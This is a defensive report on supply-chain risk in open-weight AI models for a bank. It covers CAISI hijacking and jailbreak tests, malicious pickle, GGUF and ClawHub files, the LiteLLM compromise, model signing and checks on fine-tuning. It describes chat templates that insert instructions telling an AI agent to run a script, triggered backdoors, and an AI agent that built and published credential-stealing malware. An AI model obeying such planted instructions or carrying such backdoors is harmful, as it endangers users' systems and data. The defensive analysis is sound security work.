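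A survey also cannot measure how often models are tampered with, because respondents can report only the cases they have discovered. Suppose a random sample of 3,600 organisations all said they had never found a backdoor. By the same rule that applies to clean test runs, we could infer that fewer than about one organisation in 1,200 had found one, but we still wouldn't know how many had a backdoor they hadn't found. The House committees had more access than any survey, but company documents have the same weakness, since they contain only what the company noticed.

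### How Chinese and American models behave in tests

Some critics of Chinese models argue that a company should avoid them even if it knows exactly which ones it has, because they behave worse. The US government has published tests on this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison, published in September 2025, of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. (NIST now calls it CAISSI.)

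The result that matters most to the bank concerns agent hijacking, CAISI's term for attacks in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an e-mail, a website or, in the bank's case, a customer's letter. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and stole login details. To judge how big the danger is, the bank needs the underlying rates as well as the ratio, because 12 times 1% is 12%, while 12 times 5% is 60%.

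CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model then answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In one set of questions, the model V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This would matter much more in a tool that summarises the news than in one that drafts letters about overdraft limits.

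The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said these results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But the models differed in more than nationality. The developers of at least three of the four American models did not release the weights, whereas DeepSeek released the weights of all three of its models. The gap may also partly reflect how much each developer spent on security. To isolate the effect of country, CAISI would need to compare open-weight models of similar ability and date from several developers in each country.

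CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, shows how much Chinese models can differ from one another. The evaluators placed each model in a simulated office and hid instructions with four malicious goals in e-mails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination of model, goal and hiding place, they picked the one of 31 publicly available attacks that had worked best in trial runs, then measured its success on fresh scenarios. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

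CAISI next used a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. This test was small, with one malicious goal, one hiding place and five runs. In tests of harmful requests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. CAISI had political reasons to find fault with a Chinese model, so its favourable finding on hijacking is more credible than the same finding would be from Z.ai.

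The bank could not rely on even this result for a fine-tune of GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran an 8-bit version on its own cloud servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors. It warns that the same model may behave differently through its developer's online service. A contractor's fine-tune, compressed to four bits and perhaps supplied with a different chat template, differs even more from what CAISI tested. The bank would have to repeat the hijacking tests on the file it received.

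Ordinary tests may also miss differences that appear only in certain contexts. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. This resembles a backdoor, because an apparently irrelevant phrase makes the output worse, but it is not evidence that anybody planted one. A developer who trains a model to avoid certain subjects might unintentionally make it less careful with any task that comes up alongside them.

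An organisation can check for this by giving a model the same coding tasks with and without the sensitive phrase and counting the flawed answers. If the phrase raised the true rate of flaws from 20% to 25%, the organisation would need about 1,100 answers with the phrase and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The test costs little to run, but the testers have to guess the phrase first.

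### Whether the publisher's country matters

Model weights cannot open a network connection, so when a model runs on the bank's own machines, customer data leaves only if some program sends it, such as the serving software, a connected tool or a logging service. Much of the public worry about Chinese AI concerns data, and it is largely misplaced for a model run this way. According to IANS, even the House committees accept that a company hosting the models on American servers is much less likely to send its users' data straight to China. But when an employee uses a chatbot on the developer's own servers, every question goes to the developer. The bank can block outgoing connections from the assistant's server, which protects it equally well whichever country the model comes from.

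The publisher's country is also an unreliable guide to a model's ancestry. A bank that banned Chinese publishers would still have allowed Composer 2, because its publisher, Anysphere, is American. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that country labels can hide what a model descends from. US agencies also accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models, so a Chinese model may have American influences. A label on the base model would not help the bank assess its contractor, who could add the same backdoor to a model from Alibaba, Mistral or Meta.

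Some of the committees' arguments concern the country's safety more than that of the company running the model. The committees report that cutting the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are reasons for a bank to strengthen its defences, but refusing to run DeepSeek internally would not help, because attackers can still download it.

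Dependence is a more practical concern. The committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep running the copy it already has, but it might lose access to improved versions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take six months, though it expected to replace most of its Chinese models with little delay.

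A ban also has drawbacks. In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the chairmen concede that Chinese models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more customisation. The price advantage is recent and uneven. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. Sometimes a suitable American alternative is unavailable. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried using commercial American models to help investigate. Hall reports that they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

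The evidence supports testing each model, restricting what it can reach, and treating the publisher's country as at most a reason to test more thoroughly. The bank should still record the country of origin of each model's known ancestors, because lawmakers may base rules on it. The House committees want to keep models developed in China out of the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure. They would also ban these models, with few exceptions, from government systems and from work done under federal contracts. If Congress agreed, a bank with federal contracts would have to find every affected system, including any it had bought under an American name.

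## Malicious files and tools in public repositories

Some model files can run a program on the bank's server as soon as somebody opens them, whichever country they come from. The danger depends mostly on the file format and the loading software's settings, so a few simple rules can remove much of it.

### Why opening a model can run code

Python, the language of most AI software, has a built-in method called pickle for saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of small instructions for rebuilding the object. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, explain that Python follows these instructions in order and that one of them calls a function, using a name and arguments supplied by the file. A legitimate file uses this instruction to rebuild tables of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs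 operating-system commands. Unless the loading software restricts which functions a file may call, the attacker's command runs while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, uses pickle in its ordinary save function.

Safetensors, Hugging Face's format, stores only tables of numbers and a short description of each one. The loader copies the numbers into memory and runs nothing from the file. It also rejects a file whose tables do not fill it exactly, so nobody can attach a program to the end (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). GGUF, the format of the contractor's file, also contains no code that runs when the file is opened. But GGUF loaders ignore anything after the last table, and the file includes a chat template, which can change the text the model receives.

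Researchers disagree about some other formats. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) classes ONNX, a format for moving models between toolkits, as safe, while Casey and colleagues class it as unsafe. Casey and colleagues built an attack that puts a command in an ONNX file's descriptive notes. The command does nothing until somebody runs a script that reads and executes it, but one repository can supply both the file and the script. The bank therefore has to vet everything it takes from a repository, including the example scripts.

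### Code that comes with the model

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading language models, doesn't include code for every model design. Developers of unusual models put their own Python code in the repository, and users allow it to run by turning on the "trust_remote_code" setting. Safetensors then gives no protection, because the developer's code can run before any weights load.

Attackers exploited this in September and October 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, uploaded from seven accounts and disguised as small test versions of the model Qwen2. The most popular one contained no model and installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control. The hub's automatic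 scanners did not detect it. Hugging Face removed the accounts behind the first wave after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though Pluto Security warns that this isn't the number of infected servers. The mining is better evidence of victims. The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

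Leaving the setting off would have stopped this campaign, but it has not always been enough. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) describes a flaw in Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x that let a malicious configuration file run code even with the setting off. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library. An organisation that forbids repository code also has to keep its loading software up to date.

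### What the counts measure

Any pickle file could contain a malicious command, though most don't. Casey and colleagues mainly studied potential attacks. They listed 555,755 model repositories in March 2024, examined the 4,023 most downloaded, and inserted their own commands to show that an attacker could exploit models in unsafe formats. They concluded that the hub hosts "a wide range of potentially vulnerable models". They mistakenly gave the sample a 2% margin of error at 98% confidence. Such margins apply to random samples, and the most downloaded models may differ from the rest.

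Zhao and colleagues looked for actual attacks with a program called MalHug, which extracted the code from model files and dataset-loading scripts. It checked the code for risky functions, traced how data moved through it, and looked for known attack patterns. The program ran for more than three months on an internal copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700, and nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets. Some of the malicious code stole passwords from browsers, and some opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker control it.

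Even a model with a working attack may not be part of a criminal campaign. The security company JFrog flagged around 100 models in another early scan, and about 20% of them opened a reverse shell. But according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary of the scan, JFrog acknowledged that other security researchers may have uploaded some of the models. Those models would still endanger anyone who opened them.

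The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, examined more than four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700. That is about 1.3%, or 100 times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found. The count appears to date from 2025, although the article is from May 2026, and "suspicious" covers far more than confirmed malware. The article also reports that JFrog's scanner eliminated 96% of false positives, but it doesn't give the original number of false positives, so we can't tell how many flagged models were harmless.

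The most recent count is also the lowest. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models. That is about one in 650,000 repositories, but most contain no GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 do, so the rate among those is about one in 45,000.

Düzgün's five also exclude malicious pickle files and Python scripts, and anything the hub had already taken down. Two days before the scan, Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories after an AI agent published models that stole login details, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent tested its malware on its own machine and published its own keys. JFrog, which investigated, found no sign of other victims.

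These rates don't measure the chance that the bank's next download is malicious, because the bank won't pick a repository at random and attackers try to make theirs look like the ones people want.

### Hugging Face and ClawHub in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Both were pickle files that opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an attack on real users, since they did not imitate any popular model. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* notes that several other security firms had found ways to abuse pickle files on such sites.

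Some later summaries make this case look bigger and more recent than it was. ReversingLabs' own account covers two models, but The Next Web describes the new method right after JFrog's finding of more than 100 models, so a reader could easily conclude that all of them used it and that the attack was under way in May 2026.

Scanners catch some malicious files. When Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* described pickle files that installed remote-control software, the hub was already displaying a warning about them. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), a post on a little-known site, reports that another pickle file, disguised as a Qwen2 model, got past the scanners in March 2026 and was downloaded 108 times in three days. The file's size should have exposed it, because the supposed model took up only 10.2 kilobytes, enough for about 5,000 weights at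 16 bits each.

A repository that imitated an OpenAI release attracted much more attention. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The repository had 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thinks both numbers "were almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. If so, the attacker faked popularity to win trust, and a bank that treats a high download count as a sign of safety would be easy to fool.

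The five GGUF models that Düzgün found came from two uploaders. One uploader hid a Windows remote-control program in two model files on 22 and 24 November, and on 26 November changed the chat templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that started the program. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the templates in the other uploader's three models inserted a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated this kind of template attack in the laboratory. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, which Düzgün's title calls "victims", though the article explains that the figure counts downloads and not people.

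Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the files was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it, by matching its hash to the one Düzgün had published. The bank could use the hashes in its inventory to search its own machines for a known bad file in the same way.

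ClawHub is a public store of "skills", add-ons that extend what the AI agent OpenClaw can do. A skill may include code, which runs with whatever access the agent has. The Next Web reports that Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills in the store and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, of which it traced 335 to a single operation. SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* reports that the security company Acronis found close to 600 malicious skills from 13 accounts, including 334 from one account. Koi and Acronis probably counted many of the same skills, so adding their totals would overstate the number of malicious skills.

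Snyk, another security company, classed about 900 skills, roughly 20% of those it examined, as malicious. It also found security flaws in 36% of skills, which can include careless work by honest developers. Even by the lowest of these estimates, malicious entries were far more common on ClawHub than on Hugging Face. An organisation that lets employees add skills freely therefore takes a much bigger risk than one that lets them download safetensors files.

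### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets one program use models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of it to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The added code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and database logins, and sent them to a website that did not belong to LiteLLM. A company could have had all of these stolen even if nothing was wrong with any of the models it ran.

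*Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explains that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM used when building new releases. The company had not specified a fixed version of Trivy, so a compromised version ran automatically. All the build steps shared one environment, and the compromised scanner could read the long-lived credentials that LiteLLM used to publish its software.

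FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) is an account by the company that first reported the malware. A plugin in the coding tool Cursor needed LiteLLM and fetched the latest release without the company deliberately installing it. The company noticed only because the malware had a bug that made it copy itself until the machine crashed.

Published accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible. That many downloads in 40 minutes would mean almost 3,000 a minute, but PyPI puts the usual rate for all versions of LiteLLM at about 1,700. Over PyPI's longer period, the rate is about 780 a minute. This is just under half the usual rate, which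 fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations fetch the newest version.

The other installations were set to use a specific earlier version, so they avoided the malware. LiteLLM's official ready-made server package was also safe because its developers had set every component to a specific version.

### Rules for accepting files and tools

These cases support five rules for anything that the bank takes from a public repository.

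| Rule | What it would have stopped | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only safetensors files, or GGUF files with nothing after the last table | The pickle files of 2025 and March 2026; the program hidden in GGUF files | Scripts and altered chat templates |
| Run no code from a model's repository unless somebody has reviewed it | The fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency; the fake OpenAI release | Attacks through flaws in the loading software |
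| Fix the exact version and hash of every file and package | LiteLLM, for anyone already using an earlier version; the later change to the GGUF templates | A file that was already malicious when the bank approved it |
| Install only from an internal mirror, which takes new releases after a delay and add-ons after a review | LiteLLM; most ClawHub skills | Malware that nobody has noticed by then |
| Load new files on an isolated machine with no credentials and no outside connection | Theft and remote control by the pickle files and scripts | A harmful command that a user later runs elsewhere |

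A ban on pickle files is inconvenient if a model is available in no other format. The bank can convert the file to safetensors, but this usually means loading the pickle file, which may run the attacker's command. The bank should therefore convert it on the isolated machine and copy only the new file off that machine.

Keeping software at a fixed version can also leave security flaws in place. A bank that stayed on an old version of Transformers to avoid unexpected changes would have kept the flaw that Tarre describes. Delaying new releases can also hold up repairs, so PyPI recommends pairing the delay with a check for known vulnerabilities to keep security updates from having to wait. PyPI also warns that a list of fixed version numbers is not enough without hashes, which let the installer reject a package whose contents have changed.

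PyPI's example of a delay is three days, which would have been long enough for both LiteLLM and telnyx. Attackers compromised telnyx by a similar route, and it stayed available for three hours and 42 minutes. Three days may be too short for models, since the earliest of the malicious GGUF files was online for five days before Düzgün published the finding. A delay also becomes less effective as more people use one. Researchers scan PyPI regularly, but FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware by running it, and such discoveries would take longer if everybody waited.

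An internal mirror is a store inside the organisation from which all its machines install models and software. Ant Group's mirror shows that a financial company can scan models on a very large scale, but a mid-sized bank might need only 20 models and a few hundred packages. A small mirror is easier to check. It also gives the bank one place to block a bad file, though the bank would still have to find any copies already on its servers.

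The isolated machine should be a separate computer, or at least a virtual machine. Containers, a lighter way of separating programs on one computer, may not be enough, since Antipov reports that one version of the cryptocurrency malware could escape from a container and take over the server. Tools such as LiteLLM are harder to isolate because they need some credentials to work. The bank can limit the damage by giving each tool only the credentials it needs and letting it connect only to approved addresses.

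The contractor's file needs only some of these checks. The bank can confirm that it is a GGUF file with nothing after the last table, compare its chat template with the original developer's, record its hash, and load it on the isolated machine. A technician could do this in an afternoon. The file would pass even if the fine-tune had a backdoor that hid the shell company's overdue loans, because none of these checks examines what the weights have learned.

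## What signatures and bills of materials prove

The hash in the bank's inventory will reveal any later change to the contractor's file, but not a change made before the file arrived, because the bank never saw the original. To rule out an earlier change, the bank needs the contractor to state the original's hash in a form that nobody else can forge, which a digital signature provides.

### How signing works

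Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models. With the software that supports it, signing and checking take five steps:

1. The signer's program computes a hash of every file in the release, such as the weights, tokenizer and settings.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
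3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but can't use that key to make a new one.
4. It records the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
5. Before loading the model, the recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

The recipient also needs to know whose key it is. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes one solution. The signer logs in with an existing account, and a certificate authority (a service that vouches for who holds a key) issues a certificate linking the key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. A company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't authorise, which makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model unnoticed. The recipient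 must specify in advance whose signature it expects, because an attacker can validly sign a bad model with their own account.

If the check succeeds, the bank knows that someone in control of the contractor's account signed these exact files. It doesn't know whether the training was clean, whether the contractor is honest, or whether the contractor's computer was secure before the signing. In the LiteLLM attack, the intruders stole the company's credentials for publishing its software, and they would probably also have stolen a signing key kept in the same place.

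Checking once on arrival isn't enough, because somebody inside the bank could alter the file afterwards. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. The bank should therefore check the file each time a server loads it. This is slow for very large models. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that hashing 100 gigabytes on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. At that rate, the bank's five gigabytes would take perhaps 10 or 15 seconds. Gan and Ghodsi hash the model on the graphics processor as it loads, up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor.

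### Files that the signature leaves out

A signature protects only the files in the manifest. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, left the models unchanged but altered the wrapper (the code that builds the prompt and processes the answer) and a settings file that the wrapper reads. Their changes were harmless, such as adding a banner to the answer. In the five models of their main test, the change showed up in 91–100% of answers without defences, and still in 75–82% when a signature covered the weights or software packages but not the wrapper and settings.

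Arif and colleagues attribute the failed attacks to how answers were displayed, parsed or filtered. The altered wrapper itself worked every time, so the difference between those two ranges doesn't mean that partial signing stopped a fifth of the attacks. Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack unless the attacker signs it.

The bank's GGUF file contains the chat template and the weights, so one signature covers both. That signature doesn't cover the code that inserts customer records into the prompt or a replacement template in the server's settings, so the bank has to sign those itself.

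### How many models carry a signature

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 2.02 million commits (saved changes) across 100,000 Hugging Face repositories in 2023. About 1,240 were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers couldn't find out why the other signatures failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish the signers' keys. On Maven Central, a library of Java software that generally requires signatures, 97.1% of files had one. The contrast suggests that requiring signatures on Hugging Face would increase signing more than better tools would.

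The count predates the 2025 signing standard. NVIDIA now signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue, so a buyer who wants a signed base model can find one. But most organisations run a compressed copy that someone else made from the signed model.

### Why a quantised copy breaks the link

Liu and Tsai treat a quantised file Q as the output of a calculation:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

W is the full-precision weights, and θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each table. C is the calibration data, the statistics that show which weights matter most. M is the tokenizer, template and other text. E is the environment, which includes the version of the quantising program, how it was compiled, and the processor type. The developer's signature covers W, and perhaps M. Anyone who knew all five inputs could repeat the calculation and check whether the result matched the published file.

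The environment matters because it affects when the computer rounds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.12. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.56, which becomes 1.6. If it also rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.4 + 0.12 = 1.52, which becomes 1.5. Some builds of the quantising program round once and others twice. The difference can change the scale that the program picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers, so two honest people can produce different files from the same weights.

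Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a suitable file. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion with confidence. This result was likely from the start because the format has no field for the conversion environment. Publishers could have put the details in their written descriptions, but only 19 named the version of the conversion program, and none gave the compiler or processor. In 148 of the 198 cases, the weights and calibration data were obtainable in principle. The result therefore reflects record-keeping, and someone willing to guess the missing details may be able to reproduce many of these files.

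The researchers tried this with eight files from four repositories. Using only what the publisher had disclosed, they reproduced one file exactly. They then supplied the precision of each table, which they could read from the published file, and switched off the compiler setting that causes the rounding difference. With these changes, they matched seven of the eight on a standard x86 processor. The eighth came from an older version of the program, and none of their six builds reproduced it. They also tried to recompute one model's calibration data from the same text. The results differed very slightly, but enough to change 141 of the model's 335 tables, so a publisher has to supply the calibration file itself.

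They propose that whoever quantises a model sign a manifest of all the inputs. Independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and post the result in a public log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to do the conversion themselves. This works best if everyone's program rounds the same way. In one test, the setting that achieves this worsened the model's predictions by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, that setting was not the default.

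Accepting a near match is risky, as Liu and Tsai show. A checker who allowed for every difference they measured that didn't come from tampering could miss small random edits to almost 0.2% of the weights, or about two million in a model of 1.5 billion. A careful attacker needs to change far fewer. The researchers got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing the numbers for a single word, and none of their three statistical checks detected it. Checking a random sample of blocks is no better against a small edit, because if the attacker changed only one block, the checker would have to examine 95% of the blocks for a 95% chance of finding it.

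Even an exact match shows only that the conversion was faithful. If the full-precision model already hides the shell company's loans, a faithful conversion may well preserve that fault. The trial was also an easy case, because all four repositories came from one publisher who discloses more than most.

It would be simpler for the bank to ask the contractor for the adapter, download the base model from its developer, and do the merging and quantising itself. The bank would then not need to match anyone else's file bit for bit.

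### What a bill of materials adds

A signature only identifies the signer and the files, while a bill of materials describes the files in a form that software can search. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, originally listed ordinary software components and now also have fields for AI. An entry for a model can give its version, base model, licence, training datasets, known limitations and links to documents.

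In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much of this information publishers provide. For each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, they ran a program that turns the repository's contents into a CycloneDX file. Every file had all the required fields, which are only the minimum needed to identify a model, but fields for limitations, safety risks and environmental impact were often empty. Because the researchers generated all the files themselves, the study doesn't measure how many publishers release their own bill of materials.

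It also measured whether a field was filled in, not whether the entry was true. The program copies what the uploader wrote, so if a contractor names the wrong base model, the bill of materials will repeat the mistake. Signing the document shows who made the claim, which may help in a dispute, but doesn't make the claim more accurate.

The record is stronger evidence if someone other than the supplier creates it. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that writes and signs the bill of materials during training and includes hashes of the data. If an independent company ran the training platform, the bank could rely on that company's record instead of the contractor's word.

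### Checking that the contractor did the training

Without such a platform, the bank can test the delivered model for signs of the agreed training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called vTune, in which the customer plants a harmless backdoor in its training data. The bank would copy 100 of its 20,000 examples, then add the same unusual phrase to the end of each copied question and a fixed sentence to the start of each copied answer. A language model can write the phrase and the sentence so that they blend in. When the fine-tuned model comes back, the bank asks it roughly ten of the planted questions and counts how many answers contain the fixed sentence.

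If the contractor never used the data, the sentence should almost never appear. Suppose a model had a probability p of producing it by luck. Treating the answers as independent, the chance of at least k successes in N questions would be:

P = Σ (from j = k to N) C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ

Zhang and colleagues report values of about 10⁻³³ or smaller on seven datasets. The exact figure hardly matters because all the planted answers begin with the same sentence. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard that sentence is to guess, and it is implausible that anyone could guess it.

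The method adds only about 1% to the work of training. Two small open-weight models gave the planted sentence more than 85% of the time in 11 of 14 tests. The worst result was 36%, on summaries of Japanese news, which was still above the researchers' threshold of 10%. The method also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the sentence every time.

The test is less good at catching a contractor who trains on only part of the data. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if there are 50 planted examples and the pass mark is half, a contractor would need to train on about 51% of the data for an even chance of passing. This assumes that the model learns each planted example separately, but they also found that in one dataset five examples were enough to teach the pattern. A contractor who trained on a random 5% of the bank's data would have about a 56%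 chance of including at least five of 100 planted examples, and might then pass whatever the pass mark. The bank could make this harder by planting 20 different phrases with five examples each.

A dishonest contractor might also look for the planted examples and train on nothing else. GPT-4o mostly failed to find them, but it is a 2024 model and today's models are much stronger. An ordinary search for repeated ten-word phrases did better. In two of the five datasets tested, it reached part of the planted text after covering only 0.5% of the data.

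The bigger limitation for the bank is that vTune can show that the contractor used the bank's examples but can't rule out that it added others. A contractor who added 200 examples about the shell company would easily pass.

Proof-of-Training-Steps, which Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose, does address this. An auditor follows the training as it happens. At each step the trainer reports the batch of examples d, the settings and the new weights. Training should have changed the weights according to a known rule:

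W(t+1) = W(t) − η ∇L(W(t); d)

Here L measures the model's error on the batch, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The auditor starts from the same weights, repeats the step for only the last layer or last few layers, and measures the distance between the two results. If the distance is larger than honest reruns would produce, the trainer probably used different data.

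Repeating only the last layers is up to three times as fast as the training itself. In most of the models tested, the check detected attackers altering 10% of a batch. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, where checking the last layer alone detected nothing until attackers altered 50% of the batch. This gap matters because altering 10% was enough to make the model refuse 56% of the requests containing the trigger. Checking a few more layers made detection more sensitive. The method also detected when trainers secretly ran up to three extra steps.

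The bank couldn't use this check as it stands. Seddik and colleagues say it fits poorly with LoRA, because LoRA leaves the checked layers unchanged. They tested it on models of at most 1.5 billion weights. The auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer, and somebody also has to read the declared examples, because a trainer who lists a harmful batch passes the check. Training an adapter on 20,000 examples is a fairly small job, so a bank with the staff and machines to audit every step could probably do the training itself.

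Cryptographers can in principle prove that a training run followed the rules without anyone repeating it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 15 minutes per training step for a model with about ten million weights, and the bank's model is 800 times as large.

### Models behind an API

A customer who reaches a model only through an API, a connection to the provider's servers, has no file to hash, and some providers appear to exploit this. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Researchers had used 17 such services in 187 papers, and 45.83% of the connections the auditors tested failed a check of the model's identity.

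Guan proposes that the provider sign a hash of each request together with a hash of its response. The customer could then detect whether a reseller had changed the question, cut the answer short or swapped it for another. But the signature wouldn't show which weights produced the answer, whether the provider had added hidden instructions, or whether the answer was true. A provider could run a cheaper model and still produce a valid signature. The proposal also depends on providers adopting it, and so far Guan has tested a prototype only in simulation.

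The customer can test the model itself by comparing the model's answers with those of a trusted copy, which gives statistical evidence. If the provider is fine-tuning on the customer's data, the customer can also plant examples in that data, as in vTune. Stronger evidence would come from hardware attestation, in which a protected part of the server's processor signs a statement of which program and files it loaded. The customer then has to trust the processor's maker and needs the hash of the right model for comparison.

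### The manifest the bank should demand

The bank can now replace the contractor's two-page description with a signed manifest. The marks below assume that the contractor also hands over the adapter and that the bank runs each check.

| Entry | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of every delivered file, with the contractor's signature | Verified | The bank recomputes the hashes and checks who signed |
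| Base model, exact revision and file hashes | Verified | The bank downloads that revision from the developer and compares |
| Claim that training started from this base model | Asserted | The contractor could have trained the adapter on a related model; lineage tests give only statistical evidence |
| Size of the adapter and the tables it changes | Verified | The bank can read both from the adapter file |
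| Tokenizer and chat template | Verified | The bank compares them with the developer's |
| Merging and quantising | Verified | The bank does both itself, with its own calibration text |
| Claim that training used all the agreed examples | Asserted | vTune can show that the contractor used some of them |
| Claim that training used no other examples | Asserted | Only an audit of the training could check this |
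| Number of passes over the data and other settings | Asserted | The bank would have to repeat the training |
| Contractor's test scores | Verified | The bank reruns the tests on its own copy |
| People and software with access before signing | Asserted | The bank wasn't there |

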